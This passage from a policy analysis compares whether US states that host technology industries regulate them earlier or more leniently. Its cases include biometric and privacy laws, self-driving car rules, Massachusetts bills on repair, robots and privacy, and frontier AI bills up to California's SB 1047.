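The original version of the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 1493* (2017) prohibited companies from adding anyone's biometric data to an identification database without clear notice and consent. The House technology committee, which Morris chaired, then rewrote it. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1493* (2017), the new version let a company either give notice, obtain consent or offer a way to prevent later commercial use. It covered only companies that meant to sell or disclose the data for unrelated marketing, exempted security uses, and left enforcement to the attorney general.

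The final text, now in the Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers*, also excludes data generated from photographs, video and audio recordings, so it would not have covered Facebook's photo tagging, which led to the largest settlement in Illinois.

The only people who spoke for the bill at the public hearing were two of its five sponsors. Trade groups for technology companies and retailers spoke against it, along with a sheriffs' association. Amazon took no public position. But emails obtained by Reuters show that lawmakers added text from lobbyists for Amazon and other companies, often word for word. Amazon's policy team then reported internally that the law would have "little, if any, direct impact" on its practices.

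A law firm's article, *Washington Becomes the Third State With a Biometric Privacy Law* (Anderson and Halpert, 2018), praised Washington's law as more nuanced than those in Illinois and Texas. Halpert had been general counsel to a coalition of technology, retail and advertising companies.

The contrast with Illinois is the best evidence here for the leniency view, because both laws covered biometrics and documents show that Washington's own companies weakened its law. Two other differences could explain part of the contrast. In 2008 few companies had much at stake in biometrics, but by 2017 they had seen the first lawsuits in Illinois and knew what to oppose. Republicans also led the Washington Senate in 2017. That can't explain the whole difference, because the Democratic House had already weakened the bill. But Morris may have been trying to get it through the Senate, which had rejected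 his last one.

### Washington's privacy act and health-data law

*Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation* (Feathers and Ng, 2022) reports that Washington's general privacy bill, the Washington Privacy Act, had failed several years in a row by May 2022. Local privacy and consumer groups were among those fighting the bill, and legislators and earlier press reports indicated that technology companies had supplied draft language in Washington. The repeated failures are therefore poor evidence of industry influence, or of a host state protecting its companies, since an industry with full control would have got the bill it wanted.

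In 2023 Washington went much further on health data with its My Health My Data Act, which gives people the right to have their health data deleted and bans its sale without authorization. The act also prohibits companies from using location technology to draw a virtual boundary around a clinic and track who enters. Ferrero calls it the first state law on biometric data since BIPA to let individuals sue. Nevada and Connecticut passed similar health laws that year that did not let individuals sue, so the host state was stricter than the two non-hosts.

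Abortion politics probably explains more of Washington's privacy law than hosting a technology industry does. The US Supreme Court had ended the federal right to abortion in 2022, and Democrats controlled both houses of the state's legislature. The law's right to sue is weaker than in Illinois, because plaintiffs must show an injury and there are no fixed damages. Still, the presence of Amazon and Microsoft did not stop the legislature from passing a strict law when voters cared about the subject.

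### Amazon's draft in Virginia

In 2021, Virginia became the second state with a general consumer privacy law. Its sponsor, Democratic Senator Dave Marsden, confirmed to Reuters that Amazon had drafted the bill. One of Amazon's contract lobbyists had given him the text. For neutral advice, Amazon referred him to a privacy research group that it helped fund. Marsden defended the bill by saying that nobody else was trying to write one. Consumer advocates learned of it shortly before it passed. The law bars individuals from suing under it and lets companies collect and analyze smart-speaker recordings without consent.

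Virginia is the clearest example so far of a host state regulating early but mildly, and the industry wrote its privacy law. Amazon had raised its political donations in the state from $27,750 in 2016 to $277,500 in 2020. It had also promised more than 25,000 jobs, and the House of Delegates had debated a $750 million incentive package for 14 minutes.

Trade groups urged legislators in Vermont and Minnesota to follow Virginia. In *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* (The Markup, 2021), Feathers and Ng describe this as an effort to preempt stronger protections. They counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing technology companies and their groups in 31 states that were considering privacy bills. In Utah, which is not a major host, five companies registered 23 lobbyists, 13 of them new to the state, and got a law they liked. An industry can evidently have influence without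 a local headquarters, so comparing hosts with non-hosts will understate its influence.

### Timing and strictness compared

| Law | Host? | Enacted | Who may sue | Penalty | Industry's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, breach notices | Yes | 2002 | Injured customers | Actual damages | Mutual funds opposed it |
| Illinois, biometric data | No | 2008 | Anyone whose rights a company violates | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual damages if higher | Little notice at first, then years of attempts to amend it |
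| Washington, biometric data | Yes | 2017 | Attorney general | Up to $500,000 | Trade groups opposed it, and lobbyists supplied wording |
| California, consumer data | Yes | 2018 | State; individuals after some breaches | Up to $2,500 a violation, or $7,500 if intentional | Opposed it, but preferred it to the initiative |
| Virginia, consumer data | Yes, partly | 2021 | Attorney general | Up to $7,500 a violation | Amazon drafted and supported it |
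| Washington, health data | Yes | 2023 | Attorney general and injured consumers | Actual damages, with up to $25,000 more at the court's discretion | Law firms warned of a "BIPA 2.0" |

The record favors the view that states hosting a technology industry regulate it earlier. They passed the first state laws on breach notices, posted privacy policies and general consumer data, and Washington was ahead of most states on health data. Illinois is the exception. Hosting may not be the reason, though, because California regulates most industries heavily.

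The evidence leans toward the view that places hosting a technology industry regulate it more leniently. In host states, the strictest laws needed a ballot initiative or a subject that aroused voters. Washington in 2017 and Virginia in 2021 had neither, and the companies got much of what they wanted. But Utah's law was also mild, so lacking technology companies does not by itself make a state strict.

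### How far direct democracy explains California

The initiative explains the 2018 law but not California's earlier lead, since the legislature passed the 2002 and 2003 laws in the ordinary way. Those laws cost technology companies little. When a bill threatened how they made money, the legislature let it stall and passed a similar one a year later only because the initiative would have been worse for both lawmakers and companies.

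A ballot initiative weakens an industry's home advantage. Companies can stop a bill by persuading a committee chair, as they did with the voice recordings bill, but stopping an initiative requires persuading millions of voters in public. The industry still had bargaining power because Mactaggart preferred a guaranteed law to the risk of an election. The companies won limits on private lawsuits, which later cost them so much under the Illinois law.

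Allowing ballot initiatives does not guarantee a strict privacy law, and a state can pass one without them. Washington also allows initiatives, yet its general privacy bill kept failing. Illinois has the strictest biometric rule even though its voters cannot propose ordinary laws. California had both the initiative process and a wealthy resident willing to spend $3.2 million to use it.

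## Self-driving cars in Nevada, California, Michigan and Arizona

Nevada passed the first US law on self-driving cars in 2011 because Google, which was developing its cars in California, asked it to. As with biometric data in Illinois, a state without the industry legislated first, but the Illinois legislators were reacting to a company's collapse.

Other states soon faced the same decision. Federal regulators set safety standards for vehicles and states regulate driving on public roads, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. No federal standard covered automated driving, so each state had to decide for itself. By November 2017, 21 states had passed laws on the technology and five governors had issued executive orders, according to *Research Brief on Autonomous Vehicles* (Stinnesbeck, 2017), written for Nevada's legislators.

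### Why Google asked for a law

Google had already driven more than 100,000 miles in California with a person behind the wheel. *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* (Associated Press, 2014) reported that driverless cars were "almost certainly illegal" at the time. But in *Nevada Governor Signs Driverless Car Bill Into Law* (2011), the legal scholar Ryan Calo wrote that he knew of no law prohibiting them and described Nevada's law as the first to officially approve the technology.

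Google had reason to want a law whether or not self-driving cars were already legal. A company that plans to sell a technology to the public wants to know that it is legal before a crash brings the question to court. Google also had reason to want the law early, because if a bad accident prompted the first law, legislators might set the technology back by years.

In January 2011, David Goldwater, a former Nevada legislator turned lobbyist, met Anthony Levandowski, a leader of Google's self-driving car project, at a trade show in Las Vegas. Goldwater suggested starting in Nevada, where the legislature prefers light regulation, instead of risking a fight in California. Google hired Goldwater, and test rides won over the governor. The bill passed the Assembly 36 to 6 and the Senate 20 to 1, too quickly for carmakers to influence it.

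Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then had a few months to write rules on a technology its staff did not know. Its director shelved other projects to find the $200,000 needed. This is the fixed cost in Mulligan and Shleifer's theory, and it was small. Google's lawyer traveled to the state capital to help, and the director credited him with making the rules far shorter and less onerous. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who attended a drafting session, saw Google, rather than the DMV, respond to the carmakers' suggestions. Nevada lacked the expertise that hosts are supposed to have under the early-action view, and relied on the company it was regulating to provide it.

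The rules still required companies to have already driven 10,000 miles, pass a road test with state officials and renew their permits every year, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Nevada is riding shotgun in self-driving car industry*. Some permits barred cars from driving on highways or in fog.

### California follows, then tightens

In January 2012 Google took its request to Alex Padilla, a California state senator. Padilla said that Nevada's law helped him persuade colleagues, and the Associated Press suggested this was because nobody in the state government wanted a flagship company to move jobs elsewhere. Because Google wanted the bill, the implied threat to move jobs helped it pass.

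The industry was divided. Carmakers wanted protection from lawsuits over Google equipment installed on their cars, and trial lawyers successfully lobbied against it. A legislative analyst objected that the bill would eventually allow cars with nobody inside, before the technology was ready. Padilla kept that provision, and the analyst inferred that Google had insisted on it. Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill at Google's headquarters in September 2012, fifteen months after Nevada's became law.

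The statute left the details to California's DMV, whose rules were much more demanding than the law's industry-friendly origins suggested. From 2014 a company needed a permit to test on public roads. It had to train its test drivers, try the cars in controlled conditions first, report crashes, and report every year how often the automated system disengaged or a driver took over. In April 2018 the DMV added permits for testing with nobody inside and for opening a service to the public. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

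Developers complied, and by January 2019 the DMV had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver. The federal government asked only for voluntary safety reports, and 16 developers nationwide had submitted one by late 2019.

### Michigan and its carmakers

Michigan is home to General Motors and Ford, and its laws favored companies that build cars. The first, in December 2013, allowed testing with a person ready to take over. A package of laws in December 2016 allowed cars with no driver and created a scheme for driverless fleets that only motor vehicle manufacturers could join, by certifying themselves. A software company had to qualify as a manufacturer to take part.

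Michigan's law was mild for Detroit's carmakers and harder on a developer from California, so it makes little sense to call it just strict or lenient. This pattern is close to Stigler's account of regulatory capture.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without applying for the state's $150 permit. Levandowski, who had helped Google obtain the first law, now led Uber's work on autonomous technology. Uber argued that its cars fell outside California's definition of an autonomous vehicle because a person monitored them constantly. After a week the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and a day later Uber sent its fleet to Arizona by truck.

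Arizona Governor Doug Ducey had been trying to attract the industry. His 2015 executive order let companies test cars with or without a person inside, and the state did not require them to apply. "California may not want you, but we do," Ducey said, as quoted in Quartz's *Uber is taking its self-driving cars from San Francisco to Arizona*. The Arizona Department of Transportation advertised in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that the state required no special permits or licensing.

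Uber may have been going to Arizona anyway, so its move is not clear evidence that strict regulation drives companies away. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, noted that Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona and would not say whether the dispute with California had prompted the move. Uber also kept its headquarters in San Francisco. In March 2017 it obtained the California permit it had refused, initially for two cars, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017). By then 26 other companies held one.

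Arizona still gained a good deal of testing work. By March 2018 Uber kept 40 test cars in Tempe, near Phoenix, and employed 254 people there to ride in them. In 2017 California's legislature passed three bills that eased the application process and expanded testing, but it is unclear whether Uber's departure influenced them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

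The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transportation department as contributing factors. Ducey's oversight committee had met only twice, and no state body had collected safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

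A California-style permit, which would have required operator training and active monitoring, might not have prevented the crash. Uber had obtained a California permit a year earlier, and the Tempe operator had completed a three-week training program. Arizona's more basic failure was that nobody in the state was checking for such safeguards.

Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published its own testing guidance that July, and officials there said the crash had significantly influenced it. Arizona changed less, and did not adopt permits like California's despite national coverage of the death. An order Ducey signed on 1 March, before the crash, required companies testing with nobody in the car to submit a written statement that they met certain conditions. The state had no process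 for checking the statements, and companies whose cars had an operator, like Uber's, did not have to submit one. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, legislators put much of that order into statute in 2021, by 59 votes to none in the House and 26 to 1 in the Senate.

### California takes Cruise off the road

The case of Cruise, a San Francisco company owned by General Motors, was a test of whether California would punish a local firm. City and state officials disagreed about robotaxis from the start. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state utilities commission to reject an expansion by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. It cited cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). That August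 the commission let Cruise operate commercially around the clock. The state was more lenient than the city, where the disruption happened but officials could not refuse a permit.

Within days Cruise cars were blocking emergency responders, and one collided with a fire truck. The DMV could formally sanction Cruise only by suspending or revoking a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits that month, amid claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

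Cruise never regained its permission to run cars without a driver, and by the end of 2024 General Motors had decided to stop funding the service. Withdrawing that permission was the harshest action in any of these states, and a host government took it against one of its own companies. That is hard to reconcile with the view that host governments regulate more leniently, although the earlier negotiation fits that view reasonably well.

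The DMV had acted against only one other developer, Pony.ai, which lost its driverless permit after a car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021. The company later moved its operations out of California and now works in China. The Assembly's paper does not attribute the move to the state's rules, and China was a large market in its own right. Waymo kept growing under the same regulators.

### The 2026 rules

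In December 2025 a power outage in San Francisco switched off traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. California's DMV was already rewriting its rules, partly to carry out a 2024 law that followed complaints from the city's emergency services. It adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026.

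| | Rules from 2018 | Rules from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test miles before moving to the next stage | None set | 50,000 for cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks |
| Evidence of safety | The company certifies that its cars can obey the rules of the road | A structured safety case as well |
| Sanctions | Suspend or revoke the permit | Also limit fleet size, area, hours or weather |
| Crash reports to the DMV | Only for test vehicles | For all vehicles |
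| Emergency calls | Plan for dealing with first responders | Also answer within 30 seconds |
| Trucks over 10,000 pounds | Banned | Allowed with a permit |

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the state's new rules the most comprehensive in the nation, but they have weak spots. Police can now send a company a notice when its car breaks a traffic law, though no penalty follows automatically. The rules also allow the people who assist the cars remotely to be abroad, with foreign driving licenses.

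The rules also opened a market, and the truck developer Kodiak welcomed their clarity, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Biogen had accepted regulation in Cambridge for much the same reason. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had wanted a human in every heavy truck. In 2023 and 2024, California's legislature passed bills to require one, and Governor Newsom vetoed both.

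### New York's drivers

Drivers had more success in New York, which hosts none of the leading developers. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities outside New York City opt in to driverless pilots, with a $1 million fee for each company. She withdrew the plan in February. Her spokesperson said that support "was not there", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents 28,000 drivers, and an Uber-backed drivers' group both praised the decision. Two Bronx legislators introduced a bill to ban robotaxis.

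Waymo's permit to test eight cars in New York City with a person behind the wheel lapsed on 31 March, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani did not seem eager to revive it, according to Zipper (2026) in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype*. As of September, no company had approval to run a driverless service anywhere in the state, according to Jefferson (2026) in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*.

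Lobbying money may have mattered. In the first half of 2026, Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying in New York, while Uber and a group it funds spent $13.8 million, mostly on an insurance bill that passed (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*). But Waymo's opponents also had far more votes than it did. Waymo is now funding a coalition whose advisers include a former state DMV commissioner, who hopes to win over the unions.

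New York is poor evidence that states without an industry judge it more impartially, because it hosts an industry that robotaxis would replace, driving for hire. New York protected that industry much as Texas once protected its railroads from trucks. In California, drivers faced a large local technology industry with opposing interests.

### Where the cars are now

Companies with California permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, almost half of them with nobody at the wheel. By September 2025 Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month there. Since 2021 developers have reported 1,352 crashes in California to federal regulators, compared with 435 in Arizona, 237 in Texas and fewer than 100 in every other state. Crash reports are a crude measure of activity, since dense streets produce more collisions, but they suggest that California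 has far more self-driving activity than any other state.

Strict rules did not drive the industry out of California, although they may have pushed some testing over the border. The number of companies with permits to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of about 60 to 36, which could reflect failures and mergers as easily as departures. Waymo also serves Phoenix and Austin, and by June 2026 it operated in ten US cities (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*), but a company that wants customers in many cities would have expanded beyond California under any rules. Smith, the legal scholar, doubted that passing a law had increased testing anywhere.

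California and Michigan regulated self-driving cars early, but Nevada, which did not have the industry, passed the first law at a California company's request. Although California hosted the industry, it demanded more of developers than Nevada or Arizona did, and it took a local company's cars off the road. It could require permits and still keep most of the testing because the engineers were already there. Arizona, the most lenient of the four states, was trying to attract the industry, mainly by requiring little of developers.

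## Massachusetts bills on cars, robots, personal data and AI

Nevada, California and Arizona differ not only in how many self-driving engineers work there but also in size, wealth and politics. Comparing how one state treats several industries avoids those other differences, and Massachusetts suits the comparison. It has had no car assembly plant since General Motors closed its Framingham factory in 1989. It is home to the robot maker Boston Dynamics and to many employers that hold a lot of personal data. Its universities do a great deal of AI research, but none of the leading AI developers has its headquarters there. If hosting an industry makes a state more lenient, Massachusetts should be toughest on carmakers.

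### The right to repair cars

Carmakers control the software and tools used to diagnose faults in modern cars, and independent garages complained that carmakers gave their own dealers better access. In 2012 garages and parts retailers put a measure on the Massachusetts ballot that would make carmakers sell independents the same diagnostic information and tools as dealers. The legislature passed a compromise at the end of July, too late to take the question off the ballot, and about 86% of voters approved the measure. Lawmakers merged the two laws in 2013.

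In January 2014 the carmakers' trade groups agreed to follow the terms of Massachusetts' car repair rule in every state, and in return the repair groups stopped campaigning for laws elsewhere. One national system was cheaper than fighting state by state, so even Massachusetts, with about 2% of the US population, could produce the California effect.

The 2012 law mostly left out telematics, the wireless links through which a car sends data to its manufacturer. A second ballot measure in 2020 covered them. From model year 2022, cars with telematics sold in the state must have an open, standardized platform that lets owners and independent shops access mechanical data, according to Seyfarth's *Judge Denies Industry Challenge To Massachusetts Data Access Law* (2025). The two sides together spent roughly $50 million. The measure won 74% of the vote, according to Secure Repairs' *Statement on Ruling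 Upholding Massachusetts Auto Right to Repair Law*.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents the carmakers, sued that month. It argued that federal vehicle safety law preempts the measure because an open platform would expose cars to hackers. Subaru and Kia switched off connected services in new cars sold in Massachusetts, much as Meta withheld features in Illinois. The state could not start enforcing the law until 1 June 2023, after a judge refused to block it (Duane Morris, 2023). Two weeks later federal safety regulators told carmakers not to comply, though they softened that position in August.

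A federal judge dismissed the suit in February 2025 and the carmakers appealed. At the appeal hearing a year later, one judge was "troubled" by parts of the law and the court urged both sides to try mediation, according to *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law* (Bigelow, 2026). The state attorney general rejected the idea of a compromise, and the court had still not ruled by late August 2026, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026).

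The leniency view predicts this for an industry based elsewhere. The carmakers had no local factory to threaten to close, while the garages and parts shops that stood to gain were spread across the state. But voters passed both strict versions, so the case is better evidence about the electorate than about the legislature, which preferred a compromise.

### Data security after the TJX breach

In January 2007 TJX, a discount retailer based in Framingham, disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems. They had taken data on at least 45.7 million payment cards. That summer the legislature passed a breach-notice law, five years after California's and later than most states. The law also required the state's consumer affairs office to write security standards, which were the most demanding in the country when they took effect on 1 March 2010.

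The regulation, 201 CMR 17.00, covers anyone who holds a Massachusetts resident's name together with a Social Security, driver's license or financial account number, wherever the holder is based. The holder must:

- keep a written security program and put an employee in charge of it
- encrypt the data on laptops and portable devices, and when sending it over public or wireless networks
- hire only contractors who can protect the data, and bind them by contract to do so

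California at the time asked businesses for "reasonable" security without defining it. Nevada required encryption for data in transit but no written program.

Business groups objected to the cost and got much of what they asked for. The state postponed the January 2009 start date several times, and a 2009 revision let companies scale their programs to their size and risk. A proposal to make retailers repay banks for replacing stolen cards, which Massachusetts banks supported, was also dropped. Minnesota had passed such a law in May 2007.

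The breach explains the rule's timing better than the presence of any local industry does. Lawmakers acted after a large local failure, as California's did after the theft of its payroll data in 2002. The rule applied to every employer, so it isn't evidence of whether the state is lenient toward a favored industry. It did help one local business, RSA Security in Bedford, which sold encryption products.

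### The armed robots bill

The robot bill is the clearest case of a local industry asking for regulation. In 2022 Waltham-based Boston Dynamics and five other robotics companies pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. The following year Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed a bill to make arming robots illegal, with support from Boston Dynamics, the trade group MassRobotics and the ACLU of Massachusetts. Boston Dynamics said the bill would "bring stability to an emerging market".

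The version that reached the House in 2026 bans making, selling, possessing or operating a robot or drone with a weapon attached. It also bans using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Violators would face mandatory prison sentences, according to the Athol Daily News (2026), and people harmed could sue. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026) lists the exceptions: the National Guard, federal defense work, police in situations such as bomb disposal, and research uses that the attorney general approves.

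The House passed the bill 155 to 1. In July the Senate added its own version, with sentences of up to five years, to a large economic development bill that the two chambers then had to reconcile.

These penalties are severe, but they hardly affect Boston Dynamics, which had already given up the banned business. They mainly affect companies such as Throwflame, which sells a robot dog with a flamethrower. Asked about the proposal, Throwflame told Gizmodo that only "a good robot with a weapon" could stop a bad one. Boston Dynamics had a commercial reason to want such companies stopped, since it argued that improvised armed robots damage public trust in all robots.

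California's legislature unanimously passed a similar bill in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it would restrict police too much. Opposition there centered on law enforcement, and the Massachusetts exceptions for police address much the same concern.

### The comprehensive privacy bill

Massachusetts regulated data security early but has been slow to pass a general privacy law. In October 2023 Daniel Carey, the sponsor of one House bill, said he had once hoped the state would be among the first five with a comprehensive privacy law and now hoped for the top 15, according to Communications Daily's *Mass. Legislators 'Dig In' on Data Privacy* (2023). By June 2026 the state was in line to be the 21st, according to PYMNTS's *Massachusetts Lawmakers Unanimously Pass Comprehensive Privacy Protections* (2026).

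The 2023 debate was about which model to copy. TechNet, a national trade group for technology companies, backed Carey's bill, which resembled the laws of Connecticut and Virginia, but wanted it to follow them more closely. The ACLU and Consumer Reports preferred a stricter bill based on a proposal in Congress, according to *Mass. Legislators ‘Dig In’ on Data Privacy* (2023) by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. The Virginia model, which Amazon had drafted, did not prevail. When a House committee approved a new draft in November 2025, EPIC said it would be the strongest state privacy law in the nation.

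The Senate passed its bill 40 to 0 in September 2025 and the House passed its own 146 to 0 in June 2026. Both limit what companies can collect, ban the sale of precise location data and give minors extra protection. They differ on two points:

| | Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, and individuals against large data collectors |
| Selling sensitive data | Stricter limits | Allowed for some data, if the consumer agrees |

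Senator Will Brownsberger argued against allowing private lawsuits for now because he wanted the attorney general to write regulations and find the law's ambiguities through litigation first. He also believed that no other state's privacy law allowed such suits. That is roughly right for general privacy laws, except that California allows them for data breaches.

Local employers opposed both versions. The Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce publicized an employer coalition's concerns about "cumbersome" legislation, and later business leaders' concerns about the House bill. The Connected Commerce Council, a small-business group that Google and Amazon have backed, warned that small firms could lose affordable digital tools. The floor vote for the bill was still unanimous, though lobbying usually matters more in closed negotiations than in such votes.

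A conference committee of three senators and three representatives has been negotiating since June. One House negotiator told the Worcester Business Journal that the two sides could settle their differences fairly quickly, after "dozens and dozens and dozens" of meetings over three years. They had not settled them by mid-October, when Suresh (2026), in *To maximize consumer protection*, was still arguing that a "future" law should allow private lawsuits. The ACLU of Massachusetts says big technology companies are lobbying to weaken the final text. Talks can continue until the end of the year, according to EPIC's *Mass. Privacy Bill With Private Right of Action Passes House Unanimously* (2026).

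### Police use of face recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. Somerville followed six weeks later, Cambridge in January 2020 and Boston that June. All three Massachusetts councils voted unanimously, and the ACLU of Massachusetts campaigned for the bans.

Local expertise probably helped. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, published tests in which commercial face-analysis systems got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to about a third of the time. Under the early-action view, this kind of expertise leads places that host an industry to regulate it sooner. San Francisco, which was among the first to act, also fits that view.

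None of these ordinances limited what companies could build or sell to private customers, so they are weak evidence about leniency toward an industry. The companies also had little reason to oppose Boston's ordinance by the time the city voted, because Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had paused or ended sales to police earlier that month. Boston's police commissioner had said he didn't want the technology until it was more accurate.

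The state government restricted facial recognition less than its cities did. In December 2020 the legislature passed a police reform bill that would have banned most police use of the technology, but Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign it. The compromise law lets police run searches, but in most cases they need a court order and must go through the State Police, the FBI or the motor vehicle registry. Baker objected because of concerns about policing, and companies played little visible part.

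### Who gained and who paid

| Rule | Who would bear the cost | Who asked for it | Who fought it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repair, 2012 and 2020 | Carmakers based elsewhere | Garages and parts retailers | Carmakers | Law, with an appeal pending in August 2026 |
| Data security, 2010 | All employers with residents' data | Legislators, after a local breach | Business groups | In force, after delays and revisions |
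| Armed robots | Makers of armed robots | Boston Dynamics and the ACLU | One House member voted no | Both chambers passed versions |
| Comprehensive privacy | Local employers and national platforms | ACLU, EPIC and other advocates | Local business groups, national technology groups | In conference |
| Police face recognition | Police | ACLU | Governor Baker, at state level | City bans, milder state law |

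Massachusetts has been toughest on the industry it doesn't host, but the table only weakly supports the idea that it is lenient toward its own industries. The robot bill is harsh as written, but it would not punish the manufacturers that shaped it. The data security rule, however, was the strictest of its kind and applied to every local employer.

The best predictor of success in these cases is whether someone inside the state gains from the rule and can organize, as was true of garages, robot makers and civil liberties groups. A harder test would be a rule that costs a large local industry money and brings it no benefit. The privacy bill comes closest to that, and it has moved the slowest. That doesn't prove industry influence, though, because the legislature has been slow on nearly everything this session. Lisinski (2026), in *Election season is done. Holiday season is approaching*, called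 it a new phenomenon to have so much unfinished business this late.

### Frontier AI bills and state money for AI

Senator Barry Finegold filed the state's first bill on large AI models in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, and used ChatGPT to help draft it. The bill, which never became law, would have made companies register with the attorney general and watermark their models' output. In January 2025 he filed a bill on frontier models that would also create a trust fund to support the state's AI Hub, a center for applied AI. A committee sent a redraft to the Senate's budget committee that October. Senator Mike Moore's *Massachusetts Senate Committee Advances Five AI Regulation Bills* (2025) described the redraft's primary objective as creating a permanent state board.

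Binding duties on AI developers reached the Senate floor only in July 2026, as part of the economic development bill. Large frontier developers would have to publish frameworks for avoiding catastrophes and critical safety incidents, and the attorney general could sue those that broke the rules. The 16 July text left the question of third-party audits to a new commission, according to State House News Service's *Duplex allowance, AI regulation packed into $325 million Senate bill* (2026).

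A week later the Senate adopted an amendment from Senator Rush that made independent audits mandatory. It also required outsiders to do in-depth safety testing every four months, according to Will Brownsberger's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The bill therefore became stricter in the Senate, whereas Washington's biometric bill became weaker in 2017. If it became law in this form, it would require outside checks more often than Illinois, which requires an annual audit.

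Illinois enacted its law only ten days before the Massachusetts text appeared. The timing suggests imitation, as Mulligan and Shleifer's theory would predict, but Finegold had been working on the subject for more than three years.

Companies do not seem to have publicly blocked a Massachusetts law. The Daily Hampshire Gazette described a Senate debate dominated by taxes and reported no objection to the AI section, though private lobbying could easily have gone unnoticed. The better-documented cause of delay is the order in which legislators chose to take up the bills. Representative Tricia Farley-Bouvier, who co-chairs the legislature's joint technology committee and is a privacy negotiator, said in June that "we have to do data privacy first", according to Agency Checklists (2026). Legislators in a state with a leading AI laboratory might have felt more pressure to change that order.

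Massachusetts has acted faster to fund AI than to regulate it. A 2024 economic development law authorized $100 million for the AI Hub. In April 2026 Governor Maura Healey proposed grants for using AI in fields such as life sciences, health care and advanced manufacturing. The Senate's version would authorize $75 million for developing and applying AI, plus $25 million for robotics research. These sums are limits on borrowing, and the Gazette noted that the state usually borrows far less than such bills authorize.

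The Senate's package would support local companies that apply AI while placing audit duties on developers headquartered in other states. The leniency view predicts this combination, though it may not have been deliberate. Finegold presented the support and the audit duties as compatible, saying the guardrails would "keep us safe, but also keep us competitive".

Massachusetts appears to have had no binding rule on frontier AI developers at the start of December 2026. The AI section was one of 365 policy sections in the Senate's Mass Wins Act (Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation, *MTF Summary of the Senate Mass Wins Act*, 2026), and negotiators could drop it and still pass the rest. Neither chamber held a recorded vote in the three weeks to 27 November (Katzen, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*, 2026; Daily Hampshire Gazette, *Beacon Hill Roll Call, Nov. 23-27*, 2026). If the two chambers reach no agreement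 before the session ends in early January, Finegold will have to file his bill again.

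## Frontier AI in California, 2024 to 2026

California companies would bear much of the cost of any duties the state's legislators imposed on AI developers, whereas in Massachusetts most of the cost would fall on companies in other states. The strictness of California's policy has varied widely. Governor Newsom vetoed a demanding bill in 2024 and signed a mild one in 2025. On 7 December 2026, legislators introduced several bills that would go further than any state's current law.

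### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. In February 2024 he introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing to train. Probably no model on the market at the time was that large. A developer of such a model would have had to:

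- write a safety protocol, follow it and publish a redacted copy
- keep the ability to shut the model down completely
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours

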